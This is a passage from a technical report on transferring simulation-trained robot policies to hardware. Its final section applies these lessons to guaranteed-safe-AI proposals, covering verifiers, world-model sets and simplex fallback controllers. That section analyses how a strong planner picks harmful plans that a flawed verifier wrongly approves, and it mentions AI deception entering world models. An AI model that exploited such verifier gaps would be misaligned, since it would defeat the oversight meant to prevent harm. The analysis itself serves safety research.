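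More accurate networks did not reliably produce better policies. One of the new networks predicted MuJoCo's motion more accurately than the released network at 1, 8 and 100 steps. Yet the developers' policy, which walks in MuJoCo, fell in 39% of imagined episodes inside the new network and in none inside the released one. Singh then briefly fine-tuned 18 copies of the released network on MuJoCo data. All 18 became more accurate one and eight steps ahead, but 13 produced policies that failed. Accuracy on recorded motion is therefore weak evidence of accuracy in the states that a policy reaches while it is learning.

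### Training across a hundred networks

Other work from 2025 and 2026 trains one policy over many separately trained networks, which is closer to multi-engine training. Most of it is *offline reinforcement learning*, where the policy learns only from fixed recordings.

Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, trained 100 networks to simulate the environment, all on the same recordings. Each rollout uses one network, chosen at random, throughout. The policy is trained to maximize the average return over all the networks, and it has memory, so it can infer during a rollout which network is simulating its environment. A rollout ends as soon as the networks' predictions differ more than they do anywhere in the recordings.

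Scores were scaled so that 0 stands for random behavior and 100 for an expert. The average over twelve simulated locomotion datasets was 80.1 with 100 networks, 71.6 with 20 and 65.9 with 5. A version of the policy without memory scored 75.8. The rule for ending rollouts mattered more than the number of networks or the policy's memory. Ending rollouts at a lower level of disagreement, which a tenth of the recorded data exceeds, reduced the average to 22.5. With short rollouts, training relies more on the policy's own estimates of later reward, and those estimates were much too high.

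Training over many networks did not make up for narrow recordings. Across 33 datasets, the method was among the best on 5 of the 11 with poor behavior, 5 of the 7 with decent behavior and moderate variety, and only 3 of the 15 with decent behavior but little variety. On one of these low-variety datasets, a hopping robot, subtracting a penalty for disagreement among the networks raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8. Ni and colleagues tuned two settings for each dataset using the policy's performance in the true environment. This is common in the field, but a team with only recordings can't do it.

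They also explain why they average over the networks instead of planning for the worst one. Suppose there are two slot machines and the recordings show only one, which pays out half the time. A policy that plans for the worst network never tries the unrecorded machine. A policy with memory that maximizes the average tries it briefly and keeps playing if it pays better. This loses a little if the new machine is worse and gains a lot if it is better. The example assumes that a bad try does little harm, which isn't true for a robot at the top of a staircase.

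In *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used ten networks and gave more weight to those whose predictions fit the policy's current estimates of future reward. They also penalized the policy for moving away from the behavior in the recordings. On 18 datasets, using equal weights lowered the score by 2 to 68%, and removing the penalty lowered it by 5 to 79%.

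On the half-cheetah tasks, the weights were so uneven that the policy in effect trained on between 1.3 and 2 networks, which means variety among ten networks can't explain much of the result there. The predicted returns also stayed above the policy's actual returns. Lin and colleagues take this as a sign that their method is not overly cautious, but choosing policies by their returns in imperfect simulators also produces this kind of inflation.

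*Bayesian Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Latent World Models* (2026) applies the same approach to teams of agents, drawing one learned simulator for each imagined run. *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the common rationale, which is to treat actions missing from the recordings as uncertain instead of assuming they are bad or good.

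### Missing data as a shared error

Physics engines written by different teams all include gravity, so a legged robot that loses its footing falls in every one of them, even if nobody has recorded a fall. A learned simulator has to infer this from its recordings. Dropping units, raising the temperature or retraining from new random weights changes how the network fills a gap in the data, but adds no information about what belongs there. Missing data therefore causes errors in all of these variants.

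Falls show how complete the sharing can be. A network that predicts whether a run ends usually learns by minimizing

$$L = -\sum_t \big[d_t \log p_t + (1-d_t)\log(1-p_t)\big],$$

where $p_t$ is the predicted probability of a fall and $d_t$ is 1 if the robot fell and 0 if it didn't. When the recordings contain no fall, every $d_t$ is 0, and the loss shrinks to $-\sum_t \log(1-p_t)$. This is lowest when $p_t = 0$ everywhere. A hundred networks trained from a hundred different starting points all move toward the same answer on the recorded states, and agree that the robot never falls.

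A learned simulator's predictions are arbitrary outside the recorded states. Singh's single-output networks almost never predicted a fall, while the five-output network trained on the same recordings predicted one in every episode by about step 17.

Disagreement among networks reveals some gaps in the recorded data. In the slot-machine example, the networks of Ni and colleagues disagreed about ten times as much on the unrecorded machine as on the recorded one. In the Robotic World Model, the five outputs tended to disagree more where errors were larger, with a rank correlation of 0.90 over 100 steps. But the disagreement was far too small for the size of the errors. About 68% of errors should fall within one standard deviation, and only 4.6% did. One reason is that the five outputs share 89% of their parameters. Five separately trained networks were twice as well calibrated by Singh's measure,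 but their disagreement was still far too small.

A gap in the data is easier to locate than an error that physics engines share, because the recordings show roughly where it is. An engineer can end a rollout when it leaves the recorded states, or penalize the policy for leaving them. Both measures also keep the policy from finding better behavior that nobody has recorded.

Collecting more data removes this restriction. For harder tasks, Ha and Schmidhuber propose repeatedly running the policy in the real environment, adding the results to the recordings, and retraining the network. A policy that exploits a gap then produces recordings that help fill it. For a walking robot, those recordings would have to include real falls, which simulation was partly meant to avoid.

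## How well randomized training transfers to real robots

Only a test on a real robot can expose an error that every simulator in the training set shares. Such tests are small because somebody has to watch the robot, reset it and sometimes repair it. Three tests described earlier compared policies trained with and without randomization on OpenAI's robot hand, the arm that pushed a puck, and the two balancing machines of Muratore and colleagues. In all three, the policies trained without randomization rarely or never succeeded. Results are more mixed for robots that walk, fly, navigate or assemble parts, partly because most teams changed several things at once.

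### Four-legged walking

In *Sim-to-Real*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2018) trained the Minitaur, a four-legged robot with eight motors, in the Bullet physics engine. With Bullet's standard motor model, the simulated robot learned only a slow walk, and the real robot fell immediately.

The team traced the failure to two parts of the simulator. Bullet's built-in motor control picks a force that brings the joint to its target by the *end* of the time step, while a real motor controller can only react to the angle it has just measured. Simulated motors therefore stay stable at settings that make real ones oscillate. Tan and colleagues replaced this with the equations of an electric motor,

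$$I = \frac{V - K_t\,\dot q}{R}, \qquad \tau = K_t I,$$

where $V$ is the supplied voltage, $\dot q$ the speed of the motor, $R$ its resistance, $I$ the current, $\tau$ the torque and $K_t$ a constant from the data sheet. The faster the motor turns, the less torque it can produce. Even this model was too generous, and the real Minitaur often sank onto its feet, because real torque levels off at high current. The team added that effect too.

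The other fault was that Bullet delivers sensor readings instantly, while on the robot they took 15 to 19 milliseconds to reach the neural network. The team measured this delay by sending a motor a brief spike and timing the response. They also took a Minitaur apart to weigh and measure its pieces. With the corrected simulator, the robot galloped at 1.18 meters per second (1.34 in simulation) and trotted at 0.60 (0.50 in simulation).

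Tan and colleagues then tested the remedies separately. They trained 100 controllers for each setting, took the three with the highest simulated return, and ran each three times on the robot. They measured the reality gap as the simulated return minus the real one, which reflects speed and energy use as well as falls. Controllers trained in the uncorrected simulator did well in simulation and badly on the robot, with or without random pushes during training. Controllers also failed on the robot if their training left out either the motor model or the delay.

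Randomization helped in the corrected simulator. The team varied ten quantities, including mass (80 to 120% of the measured value), delay (0 to 40 milliseconds) and battery voltage. They based most of the ranges on their own measurements, plus a small margin. They grouped randomization with the random pushes because the two had similar effects, and found that together they narrowed the gap between simulation and reality. The best controllers combined this training with only four sensor readings, which covered the tilt and rotation of the body. In all nine of their runs, the robot stayed upright for the full six seconds and traveled more than three meters.

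Controllers that also received the eight motor angles did better in simulation but worse on the robot. Tan and colleagues suspect that more inputs make the robot more likely to encounter combinations of readings that were absent from training. OpenAI's team left out the robot hand's touch sensor readings for a related reason.

Tan and colleagues also tested controllers in simulation under many conditions. Those trained with randomization had returns that varied less but were lower on average. The test changed one quantity at a time and left the others at their measured values, which favors controllers tuned to those values. Even so, the team advises using randomization only when necessary.

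### A robot that did not need it

Xie, Da and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamics Randomization Revisited*, trained trotting and pacing policies for the Laikago, another four-legged robot, in Isaac Gym with no randomization of the physics. The policies worked directly on the robot, although an earlier project had failed to make the Laikago walk without extra adaptation on the hardware.

They also measured how much each policy could withstand for ten seconds without losing its balance. The simulation figures below are averages of three policies. They tested only one policy per gait on the robot to limit the risk of damage.

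| Largest disturbance survived | Trot, simulation | Trot, robot | Pace, simulation | Pace, robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra load | 9 kg | 10 kg | 20 kg | 8 kg |
| Delay | 17 ms | 16 ms | 17 ms | 16 ms |
| Uphill slope | 11° | 4° | 13° | 4° |
| Downhill slope | 6° | 6° | 11° | 6° |

The simulator predicted the trot's performance fairly well, except on the climb, and overestimated the pace's. But the robot's delay was under 4 milliseconds, and the manufacturer's figure for body mass is typically within 5% of the true value, so even the lower results left a wide margin for the errors that randomization usually covers.

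Xie and colleagues attribute the earlier project's failure to the design of its controller. On such robots the policy sends each joint a target angle $j_d$, and a simple rule turns it into a torque:

$$\tau = k_p\,(j_d - j) - k_d\,\dot j.$$

Here $j$ is the actual angle, and the *gain* $k_p$ sets how stiffly the motor pulls toward the target. Suppose a foot touches the ground early and holds a joint 0.1 radians (about six degrees) short of its target. The first term adds 4 newton-meters of torque with a gain of 40, and 16 with a gain of 160. A joint with a low gain yields to a badly timed contact instead of pushing back hard, which helps because simulators are especially unreliable at modeling contact.

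The earlier project had used a gain of 220. Xie and colleagues trained trotting policies with a gain of 160, and these failed on the robot with or without randomization. Pacing policies that received no estimate of the body's velocity also failed either way, often falling sideways. In simulation, randomization halved the extra load the pacing policies could carry, from 18 to 9 kilograms, even though mass was one of the randomized quantities. Its main benefit was to raise the delay they tolerated from 12 to 38 milliseconds, far more than the robot needed.

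Adding randomization to the successful trotting design lowered its top speed from 1.1 to 0.9 meters per second, both in simulation and on the robot. Randomizing only the delay, by up to 20 milliseconds, let the policy tolerate 32 milliseconds of delay instead of 17, again in both settings. Xie and colleagues conclude that engineers should look for the parameters that matter and randomize only those.

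The two studies disagree less than they seem to. The Laikago policies trained without randomization failed at about the Minitaur's real delay of 15 to 19 milliseconds, but the Laikago's own delay was a small fraction of that. Whether a robot needs randomized delay may therefore depend mostly on its electronics. The Laikago tests also used moderate gaits, and Xie and colleagues expect a wider gap between simulation and reality for running and jumping. They accept that policies with memory, such as those that adapt to rough ground, need varied training conditions.

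*Isaac Sim-to-Real* (2026) describes a newer combination of the same remedies on the Unitree Go1, a small four-legged robot. The team trained with 4,096 simulated copies and varied foot friction, bounciness, body mass and starting conditions by 5 to 20%. They also trained a neural network to imitate the real motors, as earlier work had done for the four-legged robot ANYmal. Before adding this motor model, they had significant trouble transferring policies to the robot.

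### Humanoids and the case against heavy randomization

Two-legged robots fall more easily than four-legged ones, and large ones are heavy enough to break when they fall. Multi-engine training has produced policies that ran on the two-legged Unitree G1, but Lei and colleagues did not report the number of trials. In the June 2026 position paper *Too Much of a Good Thing*, Kyle Morgenstein and colleagues, from the robot maker Apptronik and the University of Texas at Austin, argue that the field should move away from broad randomization.

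According to Morgenstein and colleagues, teams once used randomization to cover the differences between simulator and robot. Too much randomization makes policies overcautious, so teams turned to measuring the robot carefully and fitting one trusted simulator to it. Morgenstein and colleagues see a new problem with this approach, because values fitted for one simulator may not be right for another, and changing simulators therefore means repeating much of the work. Multi-engine training also takes more work if each engine needs its own fit to the robot.

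They also argue that policies can learn poorly in an accurate simulator, especially for large robots. The stiffness a leg needs to support the body grows with mass times height. If every dimension doubles, mass grows eightfold and the required stiffness sixteenfold, while motor torque grows only about eightfold. Early in training, a policy tries random target angles. With such stiff joints, these angles make the motors hit their torque limits almost at once, so the policy learns slowly.

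Their alternative is the two-step transfer described earlier, in which a policy trained in MuJoCo imitates movements learned in Isaac Lab. Because only the movements carry over, the Isaac Lab simulation can be deliberately unrealistic, with soft joints and no delay, joint friction or torque limits.

The evidence for these claims is one walking policy on Apptronik's humanoid Apollo. The paper reports no trial counts and no comparison with a randomized policy. It cites one study of two-legged robots for the claim that randomization makes policies overcautious, and it gives no data on how many teams have changed their practice. *Isaac Sim-to-Real* appeared a month later and still relied on randomization, as did the hardware runs of multi-engine training. Teams may have narrowed their randomization ranges as their measurements improved, which would fit both the complaint about overcaution and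 the continued use of randomization.

### Drones

Aljalbout and colleagues cite the most impressive result, racing drones that beat champions. But a race win tests the whole system, and a winning drone's speed may come from good measurements as much as from randomization.

Racing is scored by lap time, so the speed a policy loses to caution is also easy to see. A drone whose propellers can push with four times its weight can accelerate sideways at up to $\sqrt{4^2 - 1} \approx 3.9$ times gravity in a level turn, because part of the push has to hold the drone up. If training also includes propellers that are 20% weaker, and the policy can't tell which ones it has, then to be safe it must fly every turn as if the limit were only $\sqrt{3.2^2 - 1} \approx 3.0$ times gravity. The speed a drone can hold through a turn grows with the square root of this acceleration, so the cautious policy takes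 each turn about 11% slower.

This idealized calculation leaves out air drag. The slower policy has some justification, since a drone's battery voltage sags when the motors work hard, and a policy that relies on full thrust may then miss the turn. A policy with memory could estimate the available thrust in flight and give up less speed.

### Indoor navigation

More realistic physics can be a disadvantage for robots that navigate indoors. In *Rethinking Sim2Real*, Truong, Rudolph and colleagues (2022) compared different levels of simulation fidelity for policies that navigate from camera images, using three four-legged robots (A1, AlienGo and Spot) in the Habitat and iGibson simulators. Simple models of the robot's motion, built from real-world data, improved both learning and generalization, while adding physical detail did not improve learning.

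The team gives two reasons. Detailed physics runs slowly, so a policy gets less practice in the same computing time. The policies also overfitted to inaccuracies in the simulated physics. This second reason is close to exploitation, and it suggests a different remedy from randomization, which is to leave some of the physics out. A simulator that does not compute how each foot strikes the floor has no foot-contact errors for a policy to learn. Jakobi used the same idea in the 1990s, modeling only the interactions his task required.

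Leaving out detail suits navigation because the policy mostly has to decide where to go, and a separate controller can move the legs. It wouldn't suit a policy that has to learn footsteps. A simple simulator can also contain exploitable rules, such as the one in Habitat that let agents slide along walls.

### Assembly and handling

In assembly, good simulated results often shrink on the robot, but a little practice there can restore them. Guo, Akinola and colleagues (2026), in *SPARR*, put the success rate of simulation-trained policies on demanding assembly benchmarks at up to 80%, while factories typically require 95% or more. (Tang and colleagues' IndustReal system had done better on its own pegs and gears.)

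Guo and colleagues chose ten insertion tasks in which their policies succeeded more than 99% of the time in simulation. Training had varied the robot's starting position and the positions of the plug and socket. On a real Franka arm, the same policies succeeded in about 70% of runs on average, a figure inferred from the improvement they report. They attribute the drop to inaccurate physics in the simulator and errors in the estimated position of the socket.

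They then kept the simulated policy fixed and trained a second one on the robot to add small corrections to its commands:

1. The simulated policy runs on the robot, with some random variation, until it has collected 20 successful insertions.
2. The second policy learns from those recordings and from its own attempts for half an hour. It sees two camera images and the measured forces, and earns a reward only when the part is in place.
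3. Whenever an attempt succeeds faster than the median recorded one, it joins the recordings.

After that half hour, the success rate was 95 to 100% on every task, over 20 test runs each. Twenty runs are too few to show that a policy meets a factory standard, since one that succeeds only 86% of the time still has about a 5% chance of a perfect score. But the improvement held across ten tasks. On three other tasks, which the simulated policies had never trained on, they succeeded 40 to 70% of the time before the corrections, which raised that rate by about three quarters on average.

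Learning from scratch for half an hour with the same 20 recordings worked poorly, so the simulated policy clearly helped. But the second policy also had cameras and force readings that the first one lacked, so the gain reflects both practice on the robot and better information. Guo and colleagues say the method doesn't work if the simulated policy almost never succeeds.

In *ReDex*, Li, Tabatabaee and colleagues (2026) report much weaker initial transfer. They trained a five-fingered hand in simulation to flip objects, randomizing the objects' physical properties, the joint gains and the noise, and gave the policy an adaptation method like RMA's. On the real hand, the policy flipped a block or a phone in 7 of 50 trials. It still coordinated the fingers usefully but released objects at the wrong moment.

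An operator then loosened the joints of the failing finger and guided it by hand, while the policy moved the other fingers. A new policy learned from the corrected runs and succeeded in 43 of 50 trials. The guidance took 2.4 minutes for the block. In a smaller test, a version without fingertip force readings succeeded in 4 of 10 trials and the full version in 9 of 10, so these readings probably account for part of the gain.

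Wagenmaker, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming the Sim-to-Real Gap*, train policies in simulation to explore rather than to perform the task. Such policies are more likely to transfer because bumping into a puck in varied ways doesn't take the precise control needed to push it to an exact spot. Their Franka arm used these policies to gather real experience and learned the pushing task from it. The arm succeeded in all six trials, while a policy trained for the task in simulation and transferred directly failed in all six.

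Wagenmaker and colleagues designed their method for a simulator that doesn't match reality at any parameter setting, a case where they think randomization is unlikely to work. They also prove, for a simplified class of problems, that the simulator's error limits how close direct transfer can reliably get to the best real policy, and that learning from real experience can reliably get closer. A policy that learns on the robot also gets no reward for a trick that works only in simulation.

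### Telling the remedies apart

The table collects the hardware results of this section that give both a robot and a count.

| Study | Robot and task | Tests on the robot | Without randomization | With randomization | Other measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues | Minitaur, trotting | 9 runs per setting | Wider gap between simulated and real return | Narrower gap; 9 of 9 runs upright with the best design | Motor model, delay, measured parts, few sensor inputs |
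| Xie and colleagues | Laikago, trotting and pacing | One policy per gait | Worked | Worked, with a lower top speed (trot only) | Soft joints, velocity estimate, smoothed commands |
| Guo and colleagues | Franka arm, ten insertions | 20 runs per task | Not tested | About 70% (positions varied) | Half an hour of learning on the robot: 95–100% |
| Li and colleagues | Five-fingered hand, flipping | 50 runs | Not tested | 14% | Human corrections and touch: 86% |

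Only the first two studies ran policies with and without randomization on the hardware. Both already used a design that suits transfer, so they measured what randomization adds to a good simulator and a good controller. It may add more, or nothing, when the simulator or controller is bad.

The effect of smooth motion is the hardest to isolate, because teams build it in from the start. Tan and colleagues penalized energy use in the reward. Xie and colleagues averaged each new joint command with the previous one before sending it to the motors. The insertion policies in SPARR also ran with smoothed commands, which Guo and colleagues think may have slowed the policies down. Abrupt movements lead to the violent contacts that simulators predict worst, so discouraging such movements may block some exploits by itself. None of these studies tested this by removing the smoothing.

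Five remedies that can each be on or off give 32 combinations, so testing every combination 20 times would take 640 runs. At the pace of Kadian and colleagues' tests with a small wheeled robot, that would take over 60 hours, and many of the combinations would make a legged robot fall.

Da and colleagues warn that heavily randomizing many visual features can destabilize training until the policy stops improving, which is one reason to widen randomization ranges gradually.

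### Success is not a measure of exploitation

Nearly all of these trials measured whether the robot finished the task, stayed upright or reached a certain speed. As with OpenAI's hand, these measurements can't distinguish a policy that exploits simulator errors less from one that better tolerates ordinary mismatch between the simulator and the robot.

Tan and colleagues came closest to measuring exploitation, since they compared returns in simulation and reality. They also selected the three highest scorers out of 100 in simulation, which favors controllers that score better there than they would on the real robot. The wide gap between simulated and real returns without randomization may therefore include some exploitation. But their first failure looks more like mismatch, because they suspect that Bullet's motors were too sluggish. That would have made the simulated robot slower than the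 real one could be, leaving no unrealistic speed to exploit.

A more direct test would repeat Kadian and colleagues' comparison of wall sliding switched on and off, using policies trained with and without randomization. If randomization reduces exploitation of wall sliding, the randomized policies should lose less of their score when it is switched off.

### Choosing the policy that goes on the robot

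The return in a training run rises, levels off and then fluctuates, and every point on the plateau is a slightly different policy. *Post-Convergence Sim-to-Real Policy Transfer* (Khor and Weng, 2025) describes the usual way of choosing among these policies as "cherry-picking", in which engineers try several high-scoring ones on the robot and keep one that works.

They tested how well they could make this choice using simulation. With a training program that Unitree publishes for its G1 humanoid, they trained in Isaac Gym from two random starting points and ran 13 of the policies on the real robot, which had to step in place. They then ranked the policies by their returns on the real robot and compared that ranking with several from simulation, using a rank correlation that is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones.

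Training return correlated negatively with the real ranking. Testing the policies in MuJoCo gave a correlation below 0.25, and adding a trained adversary to those tests did no better. Khor and Weng compared five other policies for a robot on an uneven course of foam pads, baseballs and frisbees. The MuJoCo ranking matched the real one exactly under one reward, but the correlation was −0.3 under a reward for stability alone. With only five policies, unrelated rankings produce a correlation that low about a third of the time.

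Their own method rates each policy by a pessimistic average of its simulated rewards, in which bad moments count for more. A number $k$ limits how far the weights may shift. For small $k$, the score is approximately

$$\bar r - \sqrt{k}\,\sigma_r,$$

where $\bar r$ is the policy's average reward per moment and $\sigma_r$ the standard deviation. With $k = 0.25$, a policy that averages 1.0 with a deviation of 0.4 scores 0.8 and loses to one that averages 0.95 with a deviation of 0.1, which scores 0.9.

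The best correlation this achieved for the 13 policies was 0.55, at $k = 2.5$. That is an improvement, but Khor and Weng tried many values of $k$ and found the best one only by comparing with the real ranking. Two unrelated rankings of 13 items have a correlation at least that strong, positive or negative, about one time in twenty. Khor and Weng also offer a proof that the pessimistic score never ranks policies less reliably than the plain average. The proof has the same weak step as the theorem about mixed engines, treating a smaller upper bound on an error as a smaller error.

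Cherry-picking also makes published success rates look better than a new team should expect from its first policy. Suppose each policy from a training run has a 30% chance of working on the robot. A team that tries ten has a 97% chance of finding at least one that works, if the outcomes are independent, and a paper that describes only one that worked would report a successful transfer. Teams may also be less likely to publish a design that never worked. Nobody has counted the abandoned attempts, so the size of this bias is unknown.

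## What the record supports for planning over sets of world models

A robot simulator is one kind of *world model*, a hand-written or learned model that predicts the results of actions. Some AI safety researchers want to check the plans of powerful AI systems against world models before anyone acts on them. An error in the world model could then let a harmful plan through, much as an error in a simulator lets a bad policy score well.

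### The guaranteed-safe-AI proposal

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes systems with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier tries to prove that a plan meets the specification according to the world model and, if it succeeds, produces a certificate that others can check. Unlike tests, which cover only the situations somebody tried, such a proof covers every situation the model describes.

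The world model can also be a set of models. One way to write the check for a plan $\pi$ and a set $\mathcal{M}$ is

$$\max_{m\in\mathcal{M}} P_m(\text{harm}\mid\pi)\;\le\;\delta,$$

where $P_m$ is the probability according to model $m$ and $\delta$ is the largest risk people will accept. If the real world behaves like one of the models in the set, the real risk is also at most $\delta$. The theorem of Chen and colleagues on randomized training rests on the same condition.

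*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defense by one of the proposal's co-authors, accepts that no model matches the world exactly. It proposes using a *sound overapproximation*, a model that leaves some things open but never rules out what really happens. For the 20-newton box, such a model might specify only that the friction coefficient lies between 0.4 and 1.0. It can't predict how far a 12-newton push would move the box, but it supports a proof that a push of less than 8 newtons never moves it. This holds on the real table, where the coefficient is 0.7.

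Domain randomization samples from such a range, while a verifier has to cover all of it. If a plan does harm in 1% of the versions, 100 random draws miss all of the harmful ones 37% of the time, but a valid proof over the whole range can't miss any.

The defense adds safeguards in case the model is wrong. A monitor compares what happens with what the model predicted and hands control to a more cautious backup if the two diverge. Operators could also approve an AI system for a limited period, after which it shuts down unless it passes the check again.

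The defense also cites Google DeepMind's table-tennis robot, which learned entirely in a simulator fitted to data. The hardest part to model was the soft rubber hitting the ball. An approximation with three extra springs was good enough for the robot to beat most human players, although nobody has proved a limit on its error. A misjudged bounce loses a point, so this case is better evidence that rough models can produce skilled play than that they can support a guarantee against rare harm. The detailed comparison with domain randomization below is this report's own.

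### The British programme

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a UK public funder, has run a programme called Safeguarded AI since mid-2024, at first under David Dalrymple. It set out to show that advanced AI could do useful work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. Dalrymple hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verifying "gatekeeper".

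In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that he canceled the part of the programme that would have developed specialized AI for the task because general AI models had improved faster than he expected, and he thought they would soon have many of the needed abilities. Ammann, the new director, writes in *Safeguarded AI* (2026) that £18 million has moved to tools for modeling and proof. Ammann also considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely now, and the programme, which ends in late 2027, concentrates on making society more resilient.

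ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page puts cybersecurity first. It announces eight projects, with £22 million in funding, to test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure. It mentions robots that work around people only in a long list of possible applications.

Software is a good place to start because engineers design programs to follow exact rules and can model them far more accurately than a rubber foot's contact with gravel. Ammann cites seL4, a formally verified operating-system core that withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. Dalrymple adds that a proof checker is harder for an AI system to game than a set of tests, because a proof must hold in every case. A proof therefore covers the cases that sampling misses, but it can still rest on a wrong description of the world.

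According to Mint's *'We will be outcompeted'* (2026), Dalrymple himself told *The Guardian* that the science needed to assume that advanced AI is reliable is "not likely to materialise in time". He sees controlling and limiting the damage as the next best option.

### What the critics reply

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing tool, argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that a proof about a world model doesn't remove the original problem, because "you've just moved it around a bit". Somebody still has to show that the model matches reality. He would rather spend that effort asking directly what could go wrong and why it would or wouldn't.

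In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson doubts that anyone can model the physical world and measure its starting conditions accurately enough to prove strong guarantees about it. His example is the Perseverance Mars lander, whose guarantee covered the onboard software but not the landing itself. In the defense, the co-author replies that a model made of ranges doesn't need exact starting conditions.

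The two sides also disagree about whether DNA-synthesis machines could prove that their products are safe for humans, as one proposal would require. Hatfield-Dodds thinks this would take a thousand years of progress in microbiology. As a shortcut, the defense suggests having a verifier check every viral protein against every protein on the membrane of a human cell. A virus needs one of its proteins to get it through that membrane, so it can't infect a person if no pair allows entry. This check would also block some useful gene therapies.

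The dispute is about whether that list of routes is complete. If the virus has a way in that nobody listed, it passes the check, and calculating the listed pairs more precisely doesn't help. Roboticists would call this a structural error. Hatfield-Dodds's remark that about 40% of human RNA is still unknown is some reason to doubt that the list is complete.

In the online discussion of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, one critic argued that planning cautiously over many models achieves little, because the hard part is finding any model that predicts well. If the models can't distinguish a security hole from safe code, a cautious planner has to reject all code. A defender replied that a model needs to predict only the quantities in the safety specification, just as someone who can't guess a building's floor plan can still be almost certain that it has a door. The critic answered that predicting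 those few quantities may take as much understanding as predicting everything else.

### Errors of one model and errors of all

The robotics record supports the idea that variation removes mistakes confined to one model. In the ten-simulator example, the plan that relied on one simulator's bug lost under the worst-case rule. Wellmer and Kwok's controllers drove better after training in many variants of a learned game. A plan that depends on one model's mistake should also fail if it must pass every model in a varied set.

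But the record also supports the critic who prioritizes prediction. Minitaur controllers trained in the uncorrected simulator performed badly on the robot, even when training included random pushes. A team with limited time should therefore probably improve its best model before varying it.

Accuracy on recorded data isn't enough either, since Singh's more accurate networks often produced policies that fell. A 2026 post from the University of York similarly argues that safety assurance requires a model that predicts what happens and also represents its own assumptions and limits.

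Shared errors are the larger problem because adding models does not remove them. The Robotic World Model audit shows how several networks can inherit the same gap from one set of recordings. World models could also share errors because their builders learned from the same textbooks or used the same AI assistant. Ten models drafted by one AI system may provide little more independent evidence than one model. Ammann expects groups of AI agents to write models and proofs on a large scale while people audit the assumptions. In the defense, the co-author rejects full automation because an AI's mistakes or deliberate deception would then enter the models.

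Defenders can reply that a set can go beyond a list of models by including an unknown force of limited size, like the forces from the random networks and adversaries in robot training. If the model of the box allows for any extra sideways force up to 2 newtons, a proof covers only pushes below 6 newtons instead of 8, but it holds whether the extra force comes from a draft, a tilted table or a cause nobody has thought of.

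If a spilled drink lowers the friction coefficient to 0.2, the box slides at 4 newtons, so an approved push of 5 newtons moves it. An allowance can cover an unidentified error only if it is large enough, and we can't work out that size from models that all contain the error.

### Average return and worst-case harm

Most of the robot policies described earlier were trained for average performance across simulators, so their successes are not direct evidence for planning around the worst case. EPOpt, which trains on the worst runs, had mixed results. One faulty simulator can also cause a worst-case planner to leave the robot standing still.

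The proposal avoids part of this problem because its worst case applies to harm. The planner could pursue performance separately, for example by solving

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_m\big[J(\pi,m)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \max_{m\in\mathcal{M}} P_m(\text{harm}\mid\pi)\le\delta.$$

When a plan's benefits are averaged across models, a model that underestimates them lowers the average a little but can't block the plan, though a model that wrongly predicts harm can still block it.

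Ammann mentions specifications that limit the risk of harm *relative to doing nothing*, which would weaken some of these vetoes. If a faulty model of a power grid predicts a blackout whatever anyone does, the plan adds no risk in that model and passes, but a model that wrongly predicts that the plan will cause a blackout still blocks it. The PhysX fault is of the second kind, because the can flew only after the robot had placed it in the basket.

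When no plan passes, the system has to fall back on an action already known to be safe. A robot arm can usually stop where it is, but a running robot can't, and neither can a power grid, where supply and demand must stay balanced at all times. A worst-case rule is therefore more practical where inaction is harmless.

### Plans that allow no trial run

Robot teams mostly succeeded by running a policy on hardware, watching what went wrong and revising the simulator or the training, as OpenAI did with its robot hand. The record supports combining randomization with real trials, but has little evidence about policies that had only one attempt.

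Some plans allow only one attempt, such as releasing an engineered organism into the wild, which can't be undone. Even harmless trials have limited value when the acceptable risk is very low. Showing with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in a million runs takes about three million runs without a failure, so below some level of risk, confidence has to come mostly from the model.

The defense would keep the system in states from which it can still recover. It describes an arrangement known as the black-box simplex architecture, which pairs an advanced controller with a simple, cautious one:

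1. While the advanced controller runs, a checker predicts where it will take the system over at least the next two steps.
2. If the cautious controller could still bring the system back to safety from there, the advanced one continues.
3. If not, the cautious controller takes over at the next step, before the system leaves the recoverable region.

Predictions over two steps leave errors little time to grow, and each step is also a small real-world trial. This arrangement would ensure that the robot can always get back from wherever it ends up, which Chen and colleagues had to assume for their theorem.

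However, the checker still uses a world model to decide which states are recoverable. OpenAI's simulated hand had no screw holes, so a checker based on it could have approved a movement that caught the block's edge in a screw hole on the real hand. An irreversible action leads to no recoverable state, so the arrangement can reject or delay it but offers no safe way to try it.

### Stronger planners

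If the set of models includes an accurate model of the world, the limit on harm holds for every plan that passes, no matter how strong the planner is. This is the proposal's main advantage over a planner that only compares average scores. The planner's strength matters a great deal if the set is slightly wrong.

Suppose the verifier wrongly approves 1% of harmful plans, and harmful plans look more profitable because they cut corners. A planner that picks the most profitable approved plan will then pick a harmful one whenever the verifier has approved one.

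| Harmful plans the planner considers | Chance that at least one passes |
|---|---|
| 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% |

A planner that picked at random from the approved plans would do far less damage. If it started with 900 safe plans and 100 harmful ones, it would pick a harmful one about 0.1% of the time. This calculation assumes the verifier's mistakes are independent. The verifier would tend to wrongly approve similar plans together, which lowers the chance that any harmful plan passes but gives the planner several to choose from when one does.

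A second verifier with its own models helps a lot if its mistakes are independent of the first one's. Together they would approve only 0.01% of harmful plans, and the chance in the middle row would fall from 63% to 1%. If both verifiers make the same mistakes, the chance stays at 63%. The gait example had the same pattern.

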